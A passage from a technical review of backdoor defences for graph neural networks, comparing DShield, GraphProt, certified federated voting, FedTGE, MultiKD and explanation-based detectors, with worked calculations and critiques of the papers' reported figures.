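RIGBD did much worse here than in its designers' main comparison, where its ASR never exceeded 0.34% and accuracy hardly fell. Even in their test on Texas, one of the small networks without homophily, its ASR was only 3.7%. Sui and colleagues set up their experiments differently. They used GIN, a different GNN design, poisoned 3% of the training data, and deliberately put unequal numbers of victims in different classes. They argue that RIGBD's training loses accuracy when many victims come from the same class, because it teaches the model only that one class is wrong for those nodes, without teaching it the correct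 class. This plausibly explains the lower accuracy, but not why more triggers worked.

DMGNN's counterfactual loss and reverse sampling both mattered. When Sui and colleagues removed the counterfactual loss, DPGBA's ASR on OGB-arxiv was 72%. When they removed only reverse sampling, the ASR still fell a long way, but accuracy on PubMed was more than 20% lower than with the full method. This suggests that finding something that flips a prediction is easier than finding only the trigger.

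### DShield: comparing models trained with and without labels

GTA, UGBA and DPGBA all change the labels of the nodes they poison. DShield, designed by Yu and colleagues, defends against such attacks and also against clean-label attacks, which keep the original labels and often use a change to the nodes' features as the trigger. Yu and colleagues identify one warning sign for each kind of attack.

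The sign of a dirty-label attack is semantic drift. A victim that originally belonged to class B now has the label A. A model trained on the labels places it among the nodes of class A, while a model trained without labels uses only the victim's features and neighbours, and places it elsewhere. The sign of a clean-label attack is attribute over-emphasis. The victims really belong to class A, so there is no such drift, but the backdoored model bases its predictions for them on the few features that the attacker altered. The most important features are therefore unusually similar across victims.

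DShield's model without labels is self-supervised, meaning that it learns from tasks it can set itself. DShield makes two altered copies of the graph by dropping edges and blanking out features. It trains the model to give a node similar representations in both copies and different nodes different ones, and to reconstruct the original features. It then looks for victims as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the poisoned graph, labels included.
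2. For each pair of nodes with the same label, measure the distance between their representations in both models, and record how much larger it is in the self-supervised one.
3. Calculate which features pushed the classifier towards each node's recorded label, and measure how much these differ between the same pairs.
4. Combine the two sets of distances, giving more weight to the set that varies more.
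5. Within each label, find a cluster that contains more than half of the nodes, and treat the nodes outside it as candidates.
6. Decide which label is the target, and return candidates with any other label to the clean set.

As an example of the second step, suppose a clean node and a victim both have the label A. The distance between them is 2 in the ordinary classifier and 9 in the self-supervised model, so the recorded drift is 7. For two clean nodes with distances of 2 and 3, the drift is 1.

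The sixth step is to give each label a suspicion score, based on how far its candidates lie from its other nodes, and look for an outlier. Suppose seven labels score 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.3 and 6.0. The median is 1.1 and the median distance from it is 0.1. The last label is 49 times that distance from the median, and no other label is more than twice that distance away. PubMed has only three labels, so any judgement about outliers there is much less reliable.

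Finally, DShield trains a new classifier to do well on the clean set and to avoid predicting the recorded labels of the flagged nodes. RIGBD also uses the nodes it flags as examples of what not to learn.

### How DShield performed

Yu and colleagues' experiments cover 21 attacks, seven datasets and two GNN designs. Ten of the attacks are dirty-label and two are clean-label attacks on node classification, five are adaptive or combined, and four target graph classification. The experiments compare their defence with six others: Prune, Prune+LD, two versions of XGBD, Anti-Backdoor Learning and randomised smoothing.

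Under UGBA on Cora, DShield reduced the ASR from 97.5% to 1.33%, and the second-best defence, Prune, reduced it to 54.47%. DShield's clean accuracy was 82.2%, against 83.0% without a defence. The 54.47% figure may overstate Prune's effectiveness, since *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* reports an ASR of 98.9% for the same attack, dataset and defence. Prune's results clearly depend on how a researcher sets up the attack.

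DShield reduced the ASR of GCBA, a clean-label attack that alters the victims' features, from 82% to 1% on Cora. Prune, which cannot remove a feature trigger, raised it to nearly 100%. Yu and colleagues suggest that cutting ordinary edges leaves the poisoned nodes with more influence. DShield also reduced DPGBA's ASR on Cora from 96% to 3%, though accuracy fell from 84.6% to 78.3%.

Some attacks still had a substantial ASR against DShield. On OGB-arxiv, an attack with a single optimised trigger node still succeeded 36% of the time, down from 83%. On PubMed, the ASR was 36% for random subgraph triggers and 46% for TRAP, which had reached only 48% without a defence.

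Some of the attack success that remains under DShield may not come from the backdoor. Yu and colleagues designed an adaptive version of UGBA that also makes victims resemble target-class nodes in a self-supervised model. On PubMed it had an ASR of 89% without a defence and 33% with DShield, but the same triggers worked on 40% of test nodes when the model's training graph contained no triggers. Yu and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot get around DShield, because the attacker has to fit the triggers before the defender trains the self-supervised model and never sees its weights. Five attacks are modest support for such a general claim. The adaptive attack also lowered the defended model's accuracy on Cora by seven points.

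DShield depends on both of its comparisons. Without the reconstruction task, the self-supervised model was much less useful, and UGBA's ASR on Cora rose to 64%. Without the step that condenses the important features into fewer numbers before measuring distances, GCBA's ASR rose to 75%. The full method takes about a minute on Cora and 20 minutes on OGB-arxiv, which faster software reduces to 3 minutes. Prune takes less than 4 seconds on either dataset.

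### Access, and the cost of flagging clean nodes

None of the five defences needs a clean validation set to find suspicious nodes or edges. They differ in what the defender has to train and in what happens to clean data they flag by mistake.

| Defence | What the defender trains | What happens to clean data flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Prune | The final classifier | The edge disappears; with Prune+LD, the nodes at both ends also lose their labels |
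| Outlier detection | An autoencoder and the final classifier | The node disappears, along with its edges |
| RIGBD | A backdoored classifier and the final one | The node stays, but training lowers its probability of the target class |
| DMGNN | A classifier and a denoising network | The node loses the edges in its explanatory subgraph |
| DShield | A self-supervised model, a backdoored classifier, a model for finding the target label and the final classifier | The node returns to training, unless it has the suspected target label; then training pushes it away from that label |

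Prune and outlier detection remove a fixed share of the graph, so they make mistakes even without an attack. On clean graphs, Prune lowered accuracy by more than three points on Cora, Flickr and OGB-arxiv, but not at all on PubMed. Prune+LD can do far more damage, reducing accuracy from 84% to 37% in Yu and colleagues' tests with random subgraph triggers on Cora.

Outlier detection deletes many genuine nodes, but these mistakes seem to matter less. In the PubMed test, it deleted 3% of the training graph, about 480 nodes, and the attacker had added only 120 trigger nodes. So at least three quarters of the deleted nodes were genuine, yet accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. The mistakes might matter more to a bank that used the same rule to screen its customers, because the unusual accounts it deleted could include the fraudulent ones it wanted the model to recognise.

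RIGBD flags fewer clean nodes. On OGB-arxiv under DPGBA, it found 90.5% of 565 victims with a precision of 93.9%, so it flagged about 510 victims and 33 clean nodes. Flagging a clean node does the most harm when the node belongs to the target class, because training then lowers the model's probability for the correct class. For a clean node of any other class, the target class should have a low probability anyway, and the only harm is losing one labelled example. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran RIGBD on six graphs with no triggers, it lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

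DShield's final check confines lasting damage from false alarms to the labels it suspects, but every false alarm within those labels does such damage. Yu and colleagues add that correct flags can do harm too, because training the model to do badly on a victim also affects its predictions for the victim's genuine neighbours.

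## 2023 to 2025: cleaning test graphs without opening the model

The node-level defences from Prune to DShield all search the training graph. A business that rents a model has no training graph and often cannot read the model's weights. It can only change the graphs it submits and decide how to use the answers. BloGBaD and GraphProt are graph-classification defences designed for this situation. Federated training creates a related problem, because a server receives models from many participants but never sees their data.

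### BloGBaD: filtering first, then fine-tuning

*Black-Box Graph Backdoor Defense*, presented at a conference in 2023, describes BloGBaD as a method with two phases. The first looks for suspect nodes in a test graph with a Gaussian mixture model, which assumes that the nodes' features come from several bell-shaped distributions. With two groups and a single feature, the density of a feature value *x* is

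$$p(x) = \pi_1 N(x; \mu_1, \sigma_1^2) + \pi_2 N(x; \mu_2, \sigma_2^2)$$

Here *N* is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and π is the share of nodes in each group. Fitting the model alternates between calculating the probability that each node belongs to each group and using those probabilities to update each group's mean, variance and share.

Suppose a 20-node graph has 16 nodes with features near 2 and four with features near 8, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. A node with a feature of 7 has a more than 99.9% chance of belonging to the small group. A node with a feature of 5, halfway between the two means, has a 20% chance, because the small group contains a fifth of the nodes.

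If the four nodes with high values are a trigger, cleaning their features should disable it. BloGBaD does this by clustering and filtering the trigger features. The abstract does not specify what replaces a filtered value, but it could be zero or the average of the ordinary group. An in-distribution trigger would have features near 2, so this phase would place it in the ordinary group and miss it.

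The second phase fine-tunes the model with a loss that penalises the poisoned features. A loss of this kind has the general form

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda R$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ measures ordinary errors, *R* grows with the model's reliance on the suspect features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the trigger always used one particular feature, for example, *R* could be the sum of the squared weights that the model applies to it. The model would then learn to ignore that feature, including in clean graphs where it is informative.

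Anyone who can edit a graph before submitting it can use the filter, but the fine-tuning requires the right to update the model. Fine-tuning also normally needs labels, which test graphs don't have. The abstract reports that BloGBaD worked on various datasets and attacks, but gives no attack success rates or accuracies.

### GraphProt: two clusterings and three ways to sample

GraphProt keeps the filter, drops the fine-tuning and adds a vote. *Defense-as-a-Service* introduced it in 2024, and *GraphProt* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) presented a revised version with a certificate. The defence works in three stages.

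GraphProt first splits the nodes of the test graph into two clusters, twice. Spectral clustering uses only the edges and divides the nodes so that few edges run between the clusters. A Gaussian mixture model uses only the features. GraphProt treats the smaller cluster from each split as suspect and deletes the nodes that are in both. Requiring both protects a genuine node that has unusual features but an ordinary position in the graph.

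The second stage takes *K* subgraphs from what remains, five by default, in one of three ways:

- **Random sampling** picks 20% of the nodes at random and keeps the edges between them.
- **Topology sampling** divides the graph into *n*/*K* clusters, where *n* is the number of nodes, and draws one node from each.
- **Topology-feature sampling** does the same, then keeps a random 80% of the features and sets the rest to zero.

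In the third stage, the model labels each subgraph and GraphProt returns the most common label. The defender needs only these *K* labels, not probabilities, trusted data or an explanation tool.

An average molecule in the AIDS dataset has about 16 atoms, so each subgraph has only about three. If a trigger occupies five of the 16, a random sample of three atoms contains two or more trigger nodes about 21% of the time. Topology sampling reduces that chance to zero if the trigger forms its own cluster, because each sample then contains exactly one trigger node and none of the trigger's internal edges.

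The formula for topology sampling sets the size of each subgraph based on the number of votes. With 22 votes, a 16-atom molecule would have less than one cluster to draw from. But *GraphProt* reports results for up to 22 subgraphs on AIDS, so those tests must have used a different size rule.

### When a majority vote removes the trigger

Voting works only if the trigger fails in most subgraphs. Suppose there are two classes, the defender takes nine independent subgraphs, and the trigger survives in each with probability *p*. A subgraph votes for the target label if the trigger survives and for the true label otherwise. The attacker needs at least five votes, which happens with probability

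$$P = \sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k} p^k (1-p)^{9-k}$$

The attacker wins about 10% of the time if *p* is 0.3 and about 73% of the time if *p* is 0.6. In the second case, the vote makes the attack more reliable than a single subgraph would. Taking 21 subgraphs lowers the first figure to about 3% and raises the second to 83%.

More votes therefore help only when *p* is below one half, and *p* varies from graph to graph. A small trigger may rarely survive sampling in a large graph but survive in most samples of a small one. This could explain why adding votes helped GraphProt without bringing the attack success rate (ASR) to zero. On the AIDS dataset, the ASR fell as the number of subgraphs rose, to 19% with random sampling, 14% with topology sampling and 6% with topology-feature sampling. Clean accuracy settled at about 90% with topology sampling and a few points lower with the other two.

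*GraphProt* varied the trigger from one node to ten on AIDS, and as the calculation predicts, the ASR rose sharply at about eight nodes, or half the average molecule. At that size the filter can also help the attacker, because if the trigger is the larger cluster, GraphProt may delete the genuine atoms in the smaller one instead.

### How well GraphProt worked

The main tests cover three GNN designs and use five-node triggers from GTA, an attack that fits a trigger to each graph. The table gives the ASR for one design, a graph convolutional network, followed in brackets by the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points. DHFR and NCI1 are two more collections of molecules.

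| Dataset | No defence | Clean model, trigger added | Random sampling | Topology sampling | Topology-feature sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 99.8% | 16.5% | 19.5% (4.1) | 14.2% (1.9) | 5.8% (4.9) |
| ENZYMES | 97.1% | 20.4% | 27.1% (3.7) | 14.3% (2.8) | 9.7% (7.5) |
| DHFR | 100% | 15.3% | 23.5% (4.0) | 17.6% (2.9) | 14.0% (6.9) |
| NCI1 | 99.5% | 9.4% | 19.4% (3.2) | 15.2% (2.7) | 16.4% (4.6) |
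| PROTEINS | 74.4% | 21.4% | 18.5% (5.2) | 11.2% (3.6) | 19.7% (4.1) |
| COLLAB | 94.4% | 10.3% | 16.2% (3.4) | 17.4% (5.1) | 19.1% (7.9) |

Topology sampling has the best balance between low ASR and high accuracy. Across all three designs and six datasets, its ASR averaged 16%, the same as for clean models on inputs with GTA's triggers, so GraphProt removed nearly all of the effect that came from the backdoor. It lost 3.5 points of accuracy on average. The detector of Downer and colleagues, which has access to the model's internals, averaged an ASR of 21% and lost 5.9 points. Randomised smoothing lost only about one point, but its ASR averaged 40%.

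Topology sampling worked less well against triggers that the attacker had not fitted to each graph. With random subgraph triggers, the average attack success rate after sampling was 12%, compared with 6% for clean models given the same triggers. With triggers based on common graph patterns, the rates were 15% and 8%.

GraphProt's small loss of accuracy is surprising, because it never retrains the model and often gives it only a few nodes. When Zhang and colleagues voted over sampled Twitter graphs, the model did no better than guessing until they also trained it on sampled graphs. One possible reason for the difference is that an atom keeps its chemical type when sampling removes its neighbours, whereas features calculated from edges change. That explanation fits COLLAB less well, because its nodes have no features of their own, yet topology sampling lowered accuracy by only 5.1 points.

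### What the certificate covers

GraphProt's certificate applies only to random sampling. Like the earlier certificate for randomised subsampling, it counts the samples that miss the trigger entirely, but it counts nodes instead of pairs of nodes. This lets it cover changes to features as well as edges. Suppose each sample draws *s* nodes from a graph of *n*, with replacement, and a trigger alters *r* existing nodes. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the shares of samples that vote for the leading label and the runner-up. Ignoring a small rounding term, the leading label is safe if

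$$2\left(\frac{n-r}{n}\right)^s > 2 - (p_A - p_B)$$

For a 16-atom molecule and samples of three atoms, a nearly unanimous vote can certify up to three altered atoms. No vote can certify four, because the left side falls to 0.84 and the right side is at least 1. The triggers in the main tests had five nodes, so the certificate does not guarantee GraphProt's experimental success against them on molecules of this size.

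For triggers on existing nodes, *GraphProt* prints this inequality with a 1 on the right instead of a 2, which appears to be a mistake. With a unanimous vote, the printed version would certify any trigger that left a single node unaltered, even though a backdoored model could give the target label to every sample containing an altered node. The paper's condition for triggers that add nodes has the correct constant, and the paper uses that condition to calculate its certified accuracies.

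Those accuracies were 36.0% on AIDS and 24.1% on NCI1, the shares of clean test graphs that GraphProt labelled correctly with a guarantee. Each graph needed 1,000 queries. The five queries used in the main tests are too few to certify the example's label against even one altered atom, because five matching votes cannot show that $p_A$ is close to 1.

The condition also assumes that the defender samples directly from the test graph. If the clustering filter runs first, a trigger can change which genuine nodes the filter deletes. A trigger of three nodes might then alter more than three nodes of the filtered graph, and the count would no longer be valid.

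### The limits of changing only the input

Filtering and voting leave the backdoor in the model. A business that relies on GraphProt must therefore run every graph through it for as long as the model is in use, and any graph containing the trigger that reaches the model by another route can still activate the backdoor. GraphProt also multiplies the number of queries by at least five, which raises the bill if the provider charges for each one.

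GraphProt's other limit is that an unusual part of a graph may be the reason for its correct label. For example, GraphProt could delete the NO₂ groups that can make a molecule mutagenic, which Jiang and Li's defence could also mistake for triggers. Such a group has one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms in a molecule that is mostly carbon, so feature clustering could put those atoms in the smaller cluster. Topology clustering could also separate the group, because a single bond joins it to the rest of the molecule.

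Even if the filter leaves the group intact, sampling a few atoms will usually break it up. This kind of error may not show in average accuracy when only a minority of graphs depend on one small structure. A defender with some labelled graphs could check for it by measuring accuracy separately for each class, or for molecules known to contain such groups.

### Federated training: splitting a graph by hashing

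In federated training, a server sends a global model to clients such as banks or hospitals. Each client trains it on private data and returns the updated model, and the server averages the returned models into the next global model. The server never receives the training graphs, so it cannot screen them, and a malicious client can poison its own data.

Yuxin Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) developed an attack and a defence for this setting in *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses*. (Xiao Yang, who led the work on BloGBaD and GraphProt, is a different researcher.) In the attack, called Opt-GDBA, each malicious client trains a generator that sets the trigger's position and shape in each graph. With 20% of clients malicious and four-node triggers, the ASR was between 78% and 99% on six datasets.

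The defence also uses a vote, but it divides the graph by a fixed rule instead of sampling it:

1. Apply a hash function to each node's index number. A hash function turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for that input. Use the result to assign the node's features to one of *T* groups, 30 by default.
2. Hash the two index numbers of each edge in the same way, and assign the edge to a group.
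3. Build *T* subgraphs. Each contains every node, but only the edges and features of its own group, with all other features set to zero.
4. Have the global model label each subgraph, and return the most common label.

Every edge and every node's features belong to exactly one subgraph, so changing one of them can change at most one vote. If the leading label *y* has $T_y$ votes and the runner-up *z* has $T_z$, each changed vote can narrow the gap by two. The number of changes that the vote can withstand is

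$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{T_y - T_z + \mathbb{1}(y < z) - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The term $\mathbb{1}(y < z)$ is 1 if *y* comes before *z* in the list of labels and 0 otherwise, because ties go to the earlier label. A vote of 22 to 8 can withstand seven changes if the leading label comes first and six if it does not. A four-node trigger can change six edges and the features of four nodes, ten changes in all, so certifying against every such trigger requires at least 25 of 30 votes.

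The rule uses no random sampling, so its guarantee holds with certainty, whereas certificates for defences that use random sampling hold only with high confidence. The guarantee assumes that the attacker cannot renumber the nodes, because renumbering would move edges and features to different groups without changing the graph.

On Bitcoin, where normal accuracy was 73%, the vote correctly labelled 44% of clean graphs and certified that no 13 changes could alter those labels. Using 50 subgraphs raised this certified accuracy to 58%. On MUTAG and PROTEINS, certified accuracy was much lower than normal accuracy because the model had never trained on subgraphs. Additional training on subgraphs of benign clients' graphs helped on these sparse datasets, but reduced certified accuracy on three denser or larger ones.

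Yang and colleagues also report a "certified backdoor accuracy" of zero, meaning that none of the triggered test graphs that had fooled the undefended model still received the target label. On every dataset, at least 92% of these graphs received their correct label. However, the certificate for a given graph only records which label won the vote, so this is a strong test result against Opt-GDBA's triggers but does not guarantee anything about other triggered graphs.

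### FedTGE: grouping clients by energy

FedTGE tries to keep malicious clients out of the global model. Wan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Backdoor Defense Against Federated Graph Learning*, designed it for node classification. It relies on a quantity called energy, which they calculate from the model's raw scores $f(v)_y$ for each class *y*, before the model converts them into probabilities:

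$$E(v) = -\log \sum_y \exp(f(v)_y)$$

A node with scores of 4 and 0 has an energy of about −4.0, and one with scores of 1 and 0 has an energy of about −1.3. Lower energy means that the node fits the data the model has learned. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Each client trains the model on its own graph in the ordinary way.
2. The client makes altered copies of its nodes by adding or deleting edges and changing features. It trains the model further to give real nodes low energy and altered copies high energy.
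3. The client sends the server its model and the energies of its nodes.
4. The server clusters the clients by their energies and excludes the cluster with the higher average.
5. The server links the remaining clients whose energies are similar, and moves linked clients' energies closer together. It then averages the models, giving more weight to clients with low energy and many links, and excludes any client with no links.

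The next table shows results with 30% of clients malicious, random four-node triggers and data divided evenly among clients. The last two datasets are a co-authorship network of computer scientists and a network of Amazon products.

| Dataset | ASR, without and with FedTGE | Clean accuracy, without and with FedTGE |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81%, 30% | 74.3%, 75.0% |
| PubMed | 96%, 43% | 86.1%, 85.8% |
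| Coauthor-CS | 80%, 30% | 85.9%, 85.6% |
| Amazon Photo | 95%, 2% | 81.6%, 80.8% |

FedTGE hardly affected accuracy, but the attack still worked on 30% to 43% of triggered nodes in three of the four networks. Most of the protection came from excluding clients. On PubMed, with data divided unevenly, the ASR was 33% with exclusion alone and 81% with reweighting alone.

The server has to trust the energies that clients calculate and report, because it cannot repeat the calculation without access to their nodes. A malicious client that knew the defence could train a second, clean model and send that model's energies with its poisoned model.

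### What remains in the global model

The certified vote does not change the global model, so every client has to run the vote on every test graph. A client that gives a triggered graph directly to the model will still get the target label. FedTGE affects the model only by limiting what enters it. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot effectively remove poisoned parameters already in the model, so a malicious client that gets through in an early round can have a lasting effect.

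More training on clean data may not remove that effect. When Yang and colleagues trained for 200 more rounds on clean graphs only, the ASR on Bitcoin fell from 99% to 95% in the default setting. It fell much further with larger triggers and more malicious clients, but never below 60%.

*MULTIKD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposed cleaning the global model after each round. The server uses the clients' models as teachers and the averaged model as a student. It runs them all on the same clean graphs and trains the student to match the teachers in which nodes produce the strongest activity in each layer, and in how similar those patterns are from layer to layer. Backdoored teachers behave normally on clean graphs, so the student should learn the ordinary task from them without the trigger.

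They compared MultiKD with both earlier defences on graph classification. The table gives the ASR under Opt-GDBA, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | No defence | Certified vote | FedTGE | MultiKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 82% (73%) | 36% (63%) | 35% (73%) | 0.5% (69%) |
| NCI1 | 80% (70%) | 74% (68%) | 24% (70%) | 0.1% (69%) |
| DD (proteins) | 79% (71%) | 62% (60%) | 73% (66%) | 6.8% (75%) |
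| AIDS | 45% (99%) | 37% (95%) | 17% (92%) | 1.1% (99.5%) |

The vote did far worse here than in the tests by Yang and colleagues, where no triggered graph kept the target label. The main reason was probably the size of the triggers. Those in the earlier tests had four nodes, while these had 30% as many nodes as the average graph and could reach many more of the subgraphs. The comparison also puts FedTGE at a disadvantage, because Wan and colleagues built it for node classification.

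MultiKD had an advantage over the other two because its server held 5% of the test set as clean, labelled data. Banks or hospitals that choose federated training to avoid sharing records may be unwilling to supply such a set. In *Fend for Yourself!*, Zhu, Mao and colleagues move the cleaning to the clients for a similar reason. Each benign client downloads the global model and purifies it, using knowledge from its own earlier training as a reference, so nobody has to trust the server.

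## 2024: combining graph features and explanation signals to detect poisoned training graphs

A defender who holds the training set can remove poisoned graphs before the final model learns from them. Guan and colleagues built XGBD to detect these graphs, but it works only if an explanation tool finds enough of the trigger. Downer, Wang and Wang (2024) argued in *Securing GNNs* that explanation tools are too inconsistent to do this reliably, so they combined seven measurements of a graph and its explanation instead.

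Downer and colleagues described their work as the first to detect poisoned graphs with explanation tools, although XGBD and the method by Jiang and Li were already public. The revised version, published in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*, adds more attacks and uses both earlier methods as baselines.

### Why the explanatory subgraph is not enough

Downer and colleagues ran GNNExplainer on one poisoned graph from each of several datasets and compared each explanatory subgraph with the six-edge trigger. For a MUTAG molecule, the subgraph contained all six trigger edges and no nodes from outside the trigger. For a protein, it contained five of the six edges, mixed with ordinary nodes and edges. For a graph from DBLP, a citation dataset, it contained all the trigger's nodes but only one of its edges. Two other tools, PGExplainer and CaptumExplainer, were also unreliable.

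Explanation tools have similar trouble on ordinary models. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) deleted edges in a tool's order of importance and checked how often this lowered the model's output faster than deleting them in random order. With a good ranking, it should do so at nearly every step. They found several widely used tools "severely lacking" on this measure, even though the tools generally gave consistent explanations when run twice on the same input. A strong trigger may be easier to find than the evidence an ordinary model uses, but a defender cannot assume that it will be.

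### The seven metrics

Downer and colleagues noticed that GNNExplainer produces both a subgraph and a record of how its loss fell during the search. That record may look unusual even when the final subgraph misses half the trigger. Their metrics use both outputs. In the table, a node's degree is its number of neighbours.

| Metric | Definition | Expected value in a poisoned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction confidence | The highest class probability that the model gives the graph | High |
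| Explainability score | How much more the prediction depends on the explanatory subgraph than on the rest of the graph | High |
| Connectivity | Edges among the explanatory subgraph's nodes, divided by the number of those nodes | High |
| Subgraph degree variance | Variance of node degrees inside the explanatory subgraph | High |
| Node degree variance | Variance of node degrees in the whole graph | High |
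| Elbow | The step at which the explanation tool's loss falls most | Far from the clean average |
| Curvature | One minus the rescaled loss at the elbow | Far from the clean average |

Confidence should be high because a trigger is a more regular pattern than anything in the varied clean graphs. Connectivity should be high because most triggers are a single connected piece, so an explanation that finds the trigger should be connected too. (*Securing GNNs* describes connectivity as the proportion of node pairs with an edge between them, but its formula divides by the number of nodes, so the value can exceed 1.)

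Node degree variance is the only metric computed from the graph alone, without a model or an explanation. In a ring of ten nodes, every node has two neighbours, so the variance is zero. If an attacker connects four non-adjacent nodes to one another, those four have degree 5, the other six still have degree 2, and the variance rises to 2.16. Subgraph degree variance applies the same idea to the explanation, on the theory that a mixture of trigger and ordinary nodes has more varied degrees than ordinary nodes alone.

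The last two metrics describe the explanation tool's loss curve. If $L_t$ is the loss at step *t*, then

$$t_e = \arg\max_t \,(L_t - L_{t+1}), \qquad \text{curvature} = 1 - \frac{L_{t_e} - \min L}{\max L - \min L}$$

If the loss values are 2.0, 1.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the largest fall follows the second step, so the elbow is 2. The rescaled loss at that step is (1.9 − 0.4) / (2.0 − 0.4) = 0.94, and the curvature is 0.06. The 2024 version used the rescaled loss, 0.94, directly.

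The tool should find a strong trigger easily, so the loss should fall early and sharply, but Downer and colleagues saw the opposite with triggers of only two nodes. They therefore measure how many standard deviations each elbow and curvature value lies from the average for the trusted clean graphs. Their printed formula keeps the sign of the difference. In that form, it would flag exactly the same graphs as the raw value, because subtracting one constant and dividing by another does not change the order of the graphs. They describe the method in terms of the size of the deviation, which makes sense only if the detector ignores the sign.

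### From seven metrics to one decision

The defender computes all seven metrics for a set of trusted graphs, 50 by default, to set a threshold for each metric. A metric is positive for a training graph if the graph's value is above the 75th percentile of the trusted values, or below the 25th percentile if the defender expects poisoned graphs to have low values. The detector flags a graph if at least a set number of its metrics are positive.

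Suppose the thresholds are 0.95 for confidence, 0.20 for the explainability score and 0.80 for node degree variance. A training graph has values of 0.99, 0.05 and 1.10 respectively, and the other four metrics are negative. Two metrics are positive in total, so the detector flags the graph if it requires two positive metrics and passes it if it requires three.

Downer and colleagues recommend two as a starting point, one for a defender who most wants to catch every poisoned graph, and three or four for a defender who wants fewer false alarms. They combine metrics because different attacks disturb different ones. Connectivity, for example, was the weakest of the seven on PROTEINS and the strongest on IMDB-BINARY, a set of graphs of actors who appeared in films together.

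The method depends on GNNExplainer. PGExplainer doesn't score nodes, so the connectivity and subgraph degree variance metrics can't be computed, and CaptumExplainer has no loss curve. With five metrics each, PGExplainer's best F1 score against random triggers was 0.83 and CaptumExplainer's was 0.77, compared with 0.91 for GNNExplainer.

### What the tests covered

The revised tests use six datasets: MUTAG, AIDS, PROTEINS, DBLP, IMDB-BINARY and IMDB-MULTI. They cover six attacks in 1,786 configurations, which vary the trigger, the dataset and the GNN design. One attack uses random subgraph triggers, and another uses the same triggers without changing labels. TRAP makes scattered edge changes, motif triggers copy common graph patterns of three or four nodes, and LIN puts a random trigger on the nodes that matter least to the prediction. Downer and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack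 against their own detector. They could not test GTA, the attack that most other defences are tested against, because of problems with the source code.

They poisoned 20% of the training graphs to have enough poisoned samples to detect. The next table gives the average F1 score across datasets for five of the attacks.

| Attack | One positive | Two positives | Three positives | Explainability score alone | XGBD |
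|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.717 | 0.786 | 0.809 | 0.537 | 0.608 |
| Clean-label | 0.828 | 0.779 | 0.650 | 0.506 | 0.571 |
| Motif | 0.744 | 0.707 | 0.558 | 0.286 | 0.193 |
| TRAP | 0.783 | 0.790 | 0.714 | 0.617 | 0.450 |
| LIN | 0.750 | 0.797 | 0.787 | 0.569 | 0.741 |

Against the adaptive attack, the detector averaged about 0.73 with two positives.

The combined detector has the higher average in every row, whether it requires one positive or two. Downer and colleagues count 34 wins in 36 combinations of attack and dataset, but the count should be 32 out of 34. They left out the motif attack on the two IMDB datasets, where it was too weak to be worth detecting, and they acknowledge two losses, both to the explainability score on TRAP.

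Those wins also depend on choosing the number of positives after seeing which graphs were poisoned. The best number was three for random triggers, one for clean-label and motif triggers, and two for TRAP and LIN. A real defender doesn't know which attack to expect and has to fix the number in advance. If it is fixed at two, XGBD does better against random triggers on MUTAG (0.789 to 0.732) and against the adaptive attack on DBLP (0.689 to 0.657). Few of the other comparisons change, and two is never far from the best choice, so choosing the number in hindsight is not the most serious problem with the scores.

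For the IMDB datasets, Downer and colleagues used triggers of 26 to 36 nodes, but the average graph has 20 nodes in IMDB-BINARY and 13 in IMDB-MULTI. Triggers of that size could only fit in unusually large graphs, and high detection scores on them don't show how well the method detects small triggers.

### How many clean graphs should the detector flag?

By construction, each metric is positive for about a quarter of clean graphs. If the seven metrics were independent, the share of clean graphs with at least two positives would be

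$$1 - 0.75^7 - 7 \times 0.25 \times 0.75^6 \approx 0.56$$

In a dataset of 1,000 graphs with 200 poisoned, the detector would wrongly flag about 444 of the 800 clean ones. Even if it caught every poisoned graph, its precision would be 31% and its F1 0.47, compared with the reported average F1 of 0.786 for random triggers.

The metrics are not independent, because three come from the same explanatory subgraph and two from the same loss curve. A clean graph that is unusual on one metric will therefore often be unusual on several, which concentrates the positives in fewer graphs and reduces false alarms.

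Overlap cannot explain the scores for a single positive, however. If one metric alone is positive for a quarter of clean graphs, then at least a quarter of clean graphs have one or more positives, however closely the metrics agree. With 800 clean graphs, that means at least 200 false alarms. The highest possible F1 is then

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 200}{2 \times 200 + 200} \approx 0.67$$

All five averages in the one-positive column are higher than this, and the average for clean-label attacks is 0.828. Either the thresholds flagged far fewer clean graphs than they should have, or much more than 20% of the graphs in the evaluation were poisoned.

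### What the accuracy figures reveal about the test sets

Downer and colleagues also report detection accuracy, which supports the second explanation. When the detector requires all seven metrics to be positive, it finds almost no poisoned graphs, with an average F1 of 0.03 for random triggers and 0.02 for clean-label attacks. The accuracy of a detector that flags almost nothing is roughly the share of clean graphs. Accuracy was 53% for random triggers and 13% for clean-label attacks, which implies that about 47% and 87% of the evaluated graphs, respectively, were poisoned.

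This conflicts with the paper's description of its sample data, in which 20% of the training data is poisoned and the rest is clean. The detector could only have produced the paper's accuracies on that mixture by missing nearly all the poisoned graphs while flagging about a third of the clean ones in the random-trigger tests and 84% in the clean-label tests. But each metric should be positive for only about a quarter of clean graphs, so at most about a quarter should be positive on all seven.

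F1 rises with the share of poisoned graphs in the mixture, even if the detector does not improve. A rule that flags every graph has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the poisoned share π, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π). The table compares this rule with the detector. The shares are estimated from accuracies averaged over many configurations, so small differences mean little.

| Attack | Estimated share of poisoned graphs | F1 from flagging every graph | Detector's F1 with two positives |
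|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 47% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Clean-label | 87% | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Motif | 58% | 0.73 | 0.71 |
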